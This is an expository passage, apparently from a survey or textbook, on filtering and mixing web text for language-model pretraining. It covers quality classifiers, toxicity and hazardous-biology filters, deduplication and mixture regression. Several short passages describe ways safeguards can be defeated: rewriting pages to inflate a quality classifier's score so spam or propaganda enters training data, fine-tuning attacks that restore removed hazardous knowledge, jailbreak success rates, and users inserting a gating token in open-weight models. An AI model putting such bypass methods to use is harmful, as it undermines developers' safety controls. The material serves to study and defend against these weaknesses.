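FineWeb-Edu's criteria are explicit, so a classifier that follows them should depend less on the style of a reference set. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two similar classifiers from Nemotron-CC.

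| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly reached a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Trained on Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Trained on Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the results section gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and over 7% for the Mixtral-based classifier. Either number is large compared with the roughly 9% of FineWeb's tokens that the filter normally keeps. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

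Some of the increase may be legitimate, because the FineWeb-Edu prompt rewards coherent, well-organized writing and a rewritten page may be clearer. But clarity is hard to use as a justification for the change in one example. A personal review of a chocolate-flavored tea scored 0.52, and the rewritten version, an encyclopedic account of how "a user" steeped the tea, scored 2.76. FineWeb-Edu rounds scores, so its filter would keep the rewritten version. A lesson on binary code already scored 4.17 and scored 4.15 after rewriting.

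Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students grade each of 100 documents using the original prompt, to find out whether the problem came from the small classifier or its teacher, Llama 3.1 70B. The human scores averaged 0.77 points below Llama's, which suggests that the teacher's grades were already too generous. However, the gap on ordinary pages could be much smaller, because the researchers chose documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, then balanced them across the range of Llama's scores.

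The team warns that someone could use this weakness to get spam or propaganda into training data. The experiment shows that the classifier's score can change substantially while the facts on a page stay the same. It does not show that the rewritten pages are bad for training, because the team did not train a language model on them. Some developers, including the Nemotron-CC team, rewrite web text in this style on purpose to improve it.

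### When stricter filtering lowers accuracy

If the score is an imperfect measure of quality, a very strict filter may do harm. Leo Gao tested this in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), using the same type of fastText classifier and Pareto rule as *The Pile*. He varied α from 1, which discards 41% of documents, to 8, which discards 93%. At each setting, he filtered as much of the crawl as he needed to collect 40 gigabytes of text, then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on it. Stricter filtering therefore didn't leave the model with less text.

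Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On several tasks, accuracy stayed near chance or was too noisy to show a trend, and the best setting differed among the rest. But on almost every task, the strictest filter was not the best.

Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, specifically the random error in any proxy. Pages with very high scores tend to have both good quality and an error that raises the score. Random error alone doesn't explain the fall, however. Suppose a page's score is its true quality plus an independent error, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A page with a score of 2 then has an expected quality of 1, and a page with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. A stricter cut would still improve quality, but by less than the rise in scores. For quality to fall, the errors must be related to something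 useful, or the collection must lose variety that matters for training.

Gao's second experiment supports this explanation. He trained another classifier to distinguish books from OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText, and used it to measure how much of the filtered text resembled books. The share stayed nearly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts declined earlier. The filter was removing whole kinds of useful writing because they were uncommon in the pages that Reddit users linked to.

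Gao's result is compatible with the steady gains that Nait Saada and colleagues found on ARC-Easy, because the two studies used different reference sets. Gao used OpenWebText2, and in the DCLM comparisons a classifier with that reference set also did worse than no quality classifier. A better reference set probably allows stricter filtering, but the OpenWebMath example suggests that there is still a limit.

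### Training on the unfiltered crawl

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. They measured the best result possible from a fixed supply of web text, regardless of how much training it takes. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl text from before 2023, and applied five filters to it.

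| Filter | Share left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| fastText English classifier | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline, with quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The team trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data for as many passes as were useful. Their main measure was average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of synthetic educational texts. All three are fairly clean English text, which should, if anything, favor the filtered data.

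For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to beat four of the five filters. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five after enough training. The best loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text, most of which the fastText classifier labeled as non-English.

Fourteen million tokens may be too few for a fair test of DCLM-Baseline, so Mohri and colleagues tested that filter with 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

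They also added deliberately useless text, either random strings built from 10,000 made-up words or new web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds harmed small models, but the damage shrank as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, adding shuffled pages eventually improved the loss, even with several times as many shuffled pages as normal ones. Only the largest amount, eight times the original sample, had not helped by the end of training. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" and "France" near each other, so a model can learn something from it. The one lasting harm was to predictions of a document's first token, where the model cannot yet tell whether the text is shuffled.

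Their explanation is that a large model can learn to handle junk separately, while a small one has to use the same limited capacity for everything. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model with several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. Adding a task does no harm if the model has enough capacity for all of them, but otherwise the tasks compete and the error rises.

False information is different, because extra capacity doesn't tell a model which of two answers is right. The paper gives a formula for the benefit of a filter in a simplified model that predicts by a weighted vote of similar training examples:

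gain = −ln(P + (1 − P) × f/t)

P is the correct answer's share of the vote before filtering, and the filter keeps a share t of the correct examples and a share f of the wrong ones. If P = 0.5 and the filter keeps half of the correct examples and a tenth of the wrong ones, the gain is 0.51 nats. If P = 0.9, the gain from the same filter is only 0.08 nats. There is no gain if the filter keeps equal shares of correct and wrong examples.

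In a small sample of web pages related to questions in four MMLU subjects, pages that supported the correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it, although most did neither. If that holds more widely, an accuracy filter would have few false pages to remove. But the sample came from a search for keywords from exam questions, so it is weak evidence about topics where false claims are common, such as health advice or conspiracy theories.

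### The projected crossover

The amount of training a model needs before it does better on unfiltered text than on filtered text grows quickly with the supply of text. A model with 1 billion parameters did better on unfiltered text than on text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through a 10-billion-token sample. A model with 80 million parameters never reached that point on the largest sample. Larger models reached it in fewer passes.

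From these results, Mohri and colleagues projected how much compute it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens to beat training on the RefinedWeb version. Their two estimates, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other four passes through the data, were both about 10^30 arithmetic operations.

The two estimates imply very different models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the first estimate corresponds to roughly 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the data, and the second to roughly 170 trillion parameters. The estimates agree on total compute, which is reassuring, but both rely on the same small experiments.

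Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The projected crossover is 2,000 times higher. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take a little under five years. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast of 10^29 operations by 2030, which is a tenth of the projected crossover. Larger runs than Grok 4 may already exist, because Epoch AI can estimate compute only for models with enough public information.

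The projection is uncertain for other reasons. It extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a supply 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and were all dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token, unlike the mixture-of-experts designs now common in large models. Small random samples contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl. The main results are for loss, and the benchmark results showed similar trends but were much noisier. The projection covers only RefinedWeb's rules, so a better filter could have a later crossover or none.

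### Limited compute and limited data

The case against filtering is compatible with the gains from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu because the experiments differ in how much text is available relative to training compute. In the DCLM comparisons, the web contains far more text than the model can be trained on, so discarding a page does no harm if a better one replaces it. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, there is enough compute to train on all the text many times, so discarding a page permanently removes information. Mohri and colleagues also expect filtering to remain important when compute is the limiting factor.

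Repetition complicates the choice. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German language models, cites earlier findings that the value of repeating the same data starts to decline after about four passes. It also cites work in which up to ten passes through strictly filtered text beat one pass through an unfiltered collection ten times as large. The model reads the same number of tokens in both cases, so quality can matter more than variety at a fixed budget. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared filtered and deduplicated collections at several compute budgets, and Mohri and colleagues likewise read their results as favoring repeated high-quality text when compute is low.

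Developers may need to loosen their filters long before they can stop filtering. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, so training on it four times gives about 15 trillion. By the common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion, and many developers now train on much more than the rule suggests. Nemotron-CC's ensemble and Olmo 3's quality tiers are two ways to use more of the web while still giving the best pages more weight.

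It is less clear how quickly to loosen the filter. In the BETR experiments, larger training runs did better with a looser cut-off. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in similar tests after allowing for noise, and they point out that the BETR result relies on extrapolation. Their models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, though, so their tests may not have reached the compute budgets where a looser filter helps. For now, a developer has to test several cut-offs at more than one model size. In languages with much less web text than English, the supply of text runs out sooner, so the cut-off matters even for fairly small models.

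## Filters for toxic and hazardous text

Developers also filter web text to stop a model from learning harmful things. Some filters target toxic language, such as insults, slurs and threats. Others target hazardous knowledge, such as technical details relevant to biological weapons.

Quality filters are a poor substitute for filters that target toxic or hazardous text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, rebuilt a GPT-3-style quality classifier and counted how many sentences it kept that harm filters had flagged. With Wikipedia as the reference set, it kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones (93.5% in the paper's text). With OpenWebText, it kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Quality filtering therefore raised the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide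 to Training Data*, found that a model produced more toxic text when its training data had been filtered for quality.

### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

The simplest harm filter is a list of forbidden words. The developers of C4 used one from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. A list takes almost no compute to apply, but it ignores how a page uses a word. A list that included "caning" as a form of corporal punishment would also remove a guide to re-caning chairs. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied a list of hate-speech terms to web text, the five most frequent matches included "slave", "married to" and "of white", which are common in history and biography.

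Toxicity classifiers learn from online comments that people have labeled as toxic or harmless. They are trained like quality classifiers, with toxic comments as the positive examples. The Dolma project, which built an open text collection, used fastText for this. Others use Perspective API, an online service that gives each text a toxicity score. The filter removes text that scores above a threshold, such as 0.8.

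These classifiers can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. Suppose 10% of the labeled comments are toxic, and the name of a minority appears in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a comment with that name is toxic with probability

0.1 × 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.005) = 40%

The name alone raises the estimate from 10% to 40%, even in a friendly sentence.

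### Precision, recall and rare pages

Harm filters have the same base-rate problem as language identifiers. Here, recall is the share of harmful pages the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed pages that are harmful.

Suppose one page in 10,000 is hazardous, and a filter has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. A million pages then include 100 hazardous ones, of which the filter removes 99. It also removes 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless pages. Precision is 99/10,098, or just under 1%, so about 99% of the removed pages are harmless.

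Low precision does less damage here than in language identification, because the developer discards the selected pages and trains on the rest. The filter removes about 1% of the harmless text and reduces the hazardous share from one page in 10,000 to about one in 990,000. The loss is more serious if the false positives all come from one subject. If medicine made up 2% of the web and every false positive were medical, the filter would remove half of all medical pages.

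A second classifier can recover many of the harmless pages. Suppose it checks only the 10,098 flagged pages, confirming 95% of the hazardous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The filter then removes 94 hazardous pages and 500 harmless ones. Precision rises to 16%, while overall recall falls to 94%. The second classifier can be a transformer, since it reads only 1% of the pages.

### Whose pages the filters remove

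Stranisci and Hardmeier measured which people common filters remove from web text. They took five samples of English pages from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents, and matched people's names to entries in Wikidata, an open database. They counted how many mentions each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans.

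| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a classifier used on the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
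| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The paper concludes that harm filters systematically reduce the representation of women. The effect is clear for the Shutterstock list, fastText and profanity-check, but negligible for Perspective API. Part of the effect comes from removing pornography, which the filters are meant to do. Among the removed mentions of Western women, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering.

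The filters also flag different text as harmful, so a developer who picks one is also choosing which kinds of harm to remove. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and fastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged.

The study covers only people with Wikidata entries, and two-thirds of the mentions were of Western men. It also did not train language models on the filtered text. Earlier work did measure how methods for making models less toxic affect them. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that such methods increased a model's loss most on text by and about marginalized groups. The model became less able to write about these groups, even positively. After strong detoxification, people also disagreed more often with the automatic toxicity measure's high scores, so further gains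 on that measure mean less. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar effect for African-American English.

### Removing hazardous biology before training

Safety training after pre-training often hides hazardous knowledge without removing it. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would stay ignorant if it never saw hazardous text.

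Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive biology, and the team dropped those that were also common in general biology papers. Documents with at least two of the remaining terms go to the second stage, a transformer fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents.

The word list flagged 8.42% of the pre-training documents. On a test set in which 36% of documents were relevant, it had 98% recall and 44% precision. Its precision on ordinary web text is probably much lower. With a threshold of 0.5, the transformer confirmed 0.94% of the pre-training documents, or about one in nine of those the list had flagged. The main experiments used a threshold of 0.0105, so the transformer cleared only documents that it scored as almost certainly harmless.

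Building and running the filter took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. If the transformer had scored every document, that step alone would have taken roughly 2.6%, assuming documents of similar length. The word list therefore saved compute, but a developer could probably do without it, especially for a larger model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with more scientific papers and instructions in a final phase of 50 billion tokens. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice biology questions used as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version without visible options, in which the model's answer is the option it rates most probable.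 Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, no options | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

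The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept about half of the original model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because they could still identify likely answers from the wording. Filtering barely reduced general ability, although filtering with the word list alone lowered MMLU by 1.7 points. The higher general average in the third row is weak evidence of a benefit, because nearly all of the increase comes from one test of predicting the last word of a passage.

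Even the two-stage filter removed many harmless documents, including a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament canceled because of Covid-19, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting source code from copying. The tests would not detect the loss of most such pages.

### Resistance to later training

To test whether further training could undo the filtering, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers on the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted learning this material for up to 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo earlier defenses. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the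 missing knowledge.

This protection is still limited. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, so a determined attacker could train for much longer. The team argues that good training data would be harder to get than computing power, and notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the test questions, and the papers used in the attack came from the public database PubMed.

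Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models performed well when they were given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of them withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. This weakness could be useful to a company that controls access to its model, because the company could give trusted users a separate database of sensitive information.

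### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways to identify harmful documents:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labeled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with written rules
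- a comparison of each document's perplexity under an ordinary model and one specialized in harmful text
- a fastText classifier on words and word pairs
- a list of names associated with weapons

The perplexity method works like Moore–Lewis selection, except that it discards documents that strongly resemble the specialized text instead of keeping them. Claude had the best F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94. FastText scored lower but needs orders of magnitude less compute than even the small model.

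These scores are a poor guide to precision on real web pages, because the test documents were synthetic answers to exam-style questions and harmful documents are much rarer on the web. If half of the test documents were harmful and both precision and recall were 96%, the false-positive rate would be 4%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall to 0.24% if one page in 10,000 were harmful.

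Claude was the best classifier in the test, but as before, this advantage did not carry over to pre-training. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second step after the small model. This two-step filter slightly increased the trained model's score on hazardous questions. Filtering with the small model alone worked better, reducing the trained model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% at the chosen threshold, with no significant loss on the general tests.

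Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because the advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing, so the result may not hold for stronger models. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the data they removed, and they left for future work the question of whether the reduction survives fine-tuning.

### Later methods and developers' disclosures

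*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer filter that works on individual tokens. This could reduce the harm from false positives, since an article on oil prices might lose a few words about a virus but keep the rest. The experiments filtered out medical content. With filtering, models with 1.8 billion parameters needed 7,000 times as much training compute to learn medicine equally well, and the effect grew with model size.

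*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead keeps the hazardous knowledge. The model learns to give hazardous answers only after a special token that the company's software inserts, and to refuse without it. The paper acknowledges that someone could get around this control. The method would offer little protection for an open-weight model, because users could insert the token themselves.

It is hard to tell how much of this research developers apply. By August 2025, several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had said they filtered pre-training data for harmful content, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that descriptions of harm filters had become more generic over time.

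### When toxic training data helps

Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at recognizing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to control after pre-training.

They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content, which made up 0% to 25% of the mix. To find where the models represent toxicity, they trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activations. These classifiers were slightly more accurate when the training mix included 4chan data. They then used activation steering, which shifts the activations away from the toxic direction as the model generates text.

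Steering works best when this direction is distinct from those for other concepts. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8, shifting the model's activations one unit along the first also shifts them 0.8 units along the second. The team expected that adding toxic examples to the training data would reduce this overlap, as it had in a small artificial model.

In the table, toxicity is on a scale from 0 to 100 and is measured using prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups. Loss is measured on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

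| Method | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

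The 4chan data made the untreated model more toxic but made the steered model much less toxic, and a 10% share of 4chan data worked best with steering. The benefit was much smaller with supervised fine-tuning. The benefit also depended on the test. Medium steering with 4chan data and strong steering without it had similar loss, and their toxicity on a second set of prompts was nearly equal, at 14.3 and 13.3. With strong steering, jailbreak attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts with 4chan data and 46% without it, a gap that could be due to chance.

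C4 had already been through a word filter, so the experiment compares very clean text with the same text plus toxic text. It does not show that an ordinary crawl contains too little toxic text.

### Knowledge and behavior

These results conflict less with *Deep Ignorance* than they appear to. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model needs no specialized facts to produce an insult, and it can learn the necessary language from ordinary text.

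They tested this idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another project, one of which was trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. This supports the distinction, but the models were small and the filters differed from those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the type of content removed may not fully explain the results.

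The two papers also assume different kinds of access. Li and colleagues' best results require the developer to steer the model whenever it runs. Someone with the weights could switch steering off, leaving a model more toxic than one trained without 4chan data. For an open-weight model, the case for removing hazardous technical text is therefore good, but the case for adding toxic text is weak. A company that controls access to its model could reasonably keep some toxic text while removing hazardous biology text.

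## Clustering and regression in composing the training data

Filters score each page separately, but the value of a page also depends on what else is in the collection. A tenth copy of the same instructions adds little, as does another news report if news already makes up half the data. Developers use k-means clustering to find pages with nearly the same meaning and to sort a crawl into groups. They use regression to decide how much of each group to train on.

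### K-means on document embeddings

K-means needs an embedding for each document and a chosen number of groups, k. It then runs as follows:

1. Pick k starting centers, for example k random documents.
2. Assign each document to the nearest center.
3. Move each center to the average of its documents.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no document changes group.

Suppose four documents have embeddings of one number each: 1, 2, 9 and 10. With k = 2 and starting centers at 1 and 2, the first groups are {1} and {2, 9, 10}, and the second center moves to 7. The document at 2 is now closer to the first center, so it joins the first group. The centers move to 1.5 and 9.5, and nothing changes after that.

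No step can increase the total squared distance between documents and their centers, so the procedure always stops. But it may stop at a poor grouping, because the result depends on the starting centers.

### Removing duplicates in meaning

MinHash finds documents that share n-grams, so it misses two guides to re-caning chairs that give the same instructions in different words. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) looks for such pairs by comparing embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

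To avoid comparing every pair, the team at Meta first runs k-means and compares only documents in the same cluster. With k clusters of equal size, this divides the number of comparisons by about k. For 440 million images and 50,000 clusters, the number fell from 1.9 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^12. Within each cluster, the method groups the documents whose similarity exceeds a threshold and keeps one from each group. It misses duplicates that land in different clusters.

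The results were best for images. Removing half of the collection lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard recognition test, only from 68.7% to 68.3%, and halved the training time. For text, Abbas and colleagues divided C4 into 11,000 clusters and trained small language models on what remained after removal. Models trained for several passes on heavily reduced data matched the perplexity of one pass through the full data with 10% to 15% less compute. They attribute the smaller gain to C4's earlier cleaning. Much of the removed text came from templates in which only a name or place differed, and one cluster consisted mostly of advertisements for Nike shoes.

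The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since the team adjusted it until the collection was the size they wanted. A high threshold removes rewritten copies, while a lower one also removes separate texts on the same subject. This may be one reason semantic deduplication slightly lowered benchmark scores in the DCLM comparisons.

*CuraWeb* (2026), a paper on web data curation, reports clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents that survived n-gram deduplication, in which up to 99.96% of the documents were duplicates. It replaces the fixed threshold with a weighted vote for pairs with a similarity between 0.90 and 1.00, which keeps some technical documents that a fixed threshold would remove. NVIDIA's data curation toolkit still includes the original method.

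### Leverage scores and variety

A collection can contain no duplicates and still lack variety, a distinction that Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, draws in a survey of the field. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, select for variety with a tool from linear regression. In regression, an observation has high leverage if its inputs are unusual, because it can then pull the fitted line strongly toward itself. For a candidate page with embedding z, the score is

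ℓ(z) = zᵀ (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ z

where X holds the embeddings of the n pages selected so far and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the ten selected pages are nine about cooking, at (1, 0), and one about programming, at (0, 1). Ignoring λ, another cooking page scores 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 and another programming page scores 1/0.1 = 10, so the method would pick the programming page. It works through a crawl in batches of 1,024 pages, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring pages and updating the formula.

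The team compared this method with the DCLM quality classifier by training 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens. In the table, code loss is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average on seven language tests. For the last two columns, the team replaced 30% of the web text with code.

| Web pages used | Code loss, web only | Accuracy, web only | Code loss, with code | Accuracy, with code |
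|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2.73 | 47.7% | 0.645 | 49.3% |
| Top 40% by leverage | 2.56 | 48.9% | 0.625 | 49.9% |
| Top 40% by quality | 2.67 | 50.2% | 0.637 | 51.5% |

The quality classifier was better for language, and leverage selection was better for code. Ma and colleagues conclude that quality filtering removes too much code-related web text. That is true relative to leverage selection, but the quality classifier still gave a lower code loss than random selection.

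Leverage scores need no reference set, which is useful for material such as code, where quality is hard to define. When Ma and colleagues used them to choose the code and kept the quality-filtered web text, code loss fell from 0.663 to 0.637. But high leverage shows only that a page is unusual, so garbled text can have it too. The web pages in these experiments had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated, and the method probably depends on that. Ma and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to combine quality and variety when selecting web pages.

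### Mixture choice as a regression problem

After dividing a collection into groups, either with k-means or by known source, developers must set each group's share of the training data. Many use the approach described earlier for Olmo 3, in which they fit a regression to the results of many tiny models, called proxy models, and pick the mixture with the best predicted result.

Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that statisticians have long studied this problem for recipes and chemical products. The shares must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Henry Scheffé's model of 1958 handles this with one term for each ingredient and one for each pair. For two sources with shares x₁ and x₂, it is

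loss = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂

If β₁₂ is negative, the two sources together give a lower loss than their separate effects would suggest.

Suppose a developer trains four proxy models on mixtures of web text and books, with web shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The table shows the measured losses and the predictions of three regressions.

| Web share | Measured loss | Linear | With pair term | Two boosted trees |
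|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.62 | 3.56 | 3.62 | 3.54 |
| 40% | 3.38 | 3.44 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| 60% | 3.26 | 3.32 | 3.26 | 3.30 |
| 80% | 3.26 | 3.20 | 3.26 | 3.30 |
| 100% | – | 3.08 | 3.38 | 3.30 |

The linear model predicts a loss of 3.68 − 0.6x for a web share of x, so its best mixture is 100% web text. Every linear model has this problem, because its predicted loss is lowest when all the data comes from a single source, unless two sources tie. With the pair term, the fit is 3.38x + 3.98(1 − x) − 1.5x(1 − x), which is lowest at 70% web text, with a loss of about 3.25. The developer would then train the large model on 70% web text and 30% books.

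Boosted trees, by contrast, combine many small decision trees. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether the web share is above 30%, and predicts one number for each combination of results. Boosting starts from the average, 3.38 here, and fits a small tree to the remaining errors. It adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, fits another tree to the new errors, and so on.

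In the example, the first tree splits at 30% web text. The average error is +0.24 below the split and −0.08 above it. Adding half of each error changes the predictions to 3.50 and 3.34. The second tree splits at 50%, adding 0.04 to the predictions below the split and subtracting 0.04 from those above it, which gives the last column. With only four runs, all mixtures with more than 50% web text get the same prediction, so the trees can't be used to choose among them. With hundreds of runs, boosted trees can fit complicated curves and interactions without a formula chosen in advance.

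### RegMix

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to 17 sources from the Pile. They trained 512 proxy models on 1 billion tokens each. Each model had 1 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They drew the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1, and based the distribution on the size of each source. The target was the loss on Pile-CC, the part of the Pile that comes from Common Crawl.

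They fitted a linear model and boosted trees (using the LightGBM library) and tested both on new mixtures. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Regression | 1M parameters, 1B tokens | 60M parameters, 1B tokens | 1B parameters, 25B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
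| Boosted trees | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The number of proxy models mattered more than the length of each run. For the same total compute, training 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than training 128 models on 0.8 billion each.

Predicting the loss for a million mixtures took less than 10 seconds on a processor. The team averaged the 100 best mixtures and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the averaged mixture. The model scored 47.3% on average over 14 tests, compared with 45.1% for the Pile's original proportions. DoReMi, an earlier method that adjusts the shares while a proxy model trains, gave 46.8% and needed about ten times as much compute to find its mixture. But training only on the web text in Pile-CC also gave 46.8%, so most of the improvement was possible without any regression.

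Mao and Du reanalyzed the RegMix data and found that several sources that looked weak individually were useful in combination with web text. Their simulations suggest that choosing the proxy mixtures by statistical design instead of at random would save about a quarter of the runs.

### The method behind Olmo 3

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, compared several regressions while developing the mixing method for Olmo 3. With 24 web topics, boosted trees needed more than 118 proxy runs for a good fit. The best results came from a simpler formula:

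loss = c + e^(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares, and the regression finds the constants. The team recommends about three runs per group, or 75 for 24 topics. RegMix had about 30 runs per source, which helps explain why boosted trees did well there.

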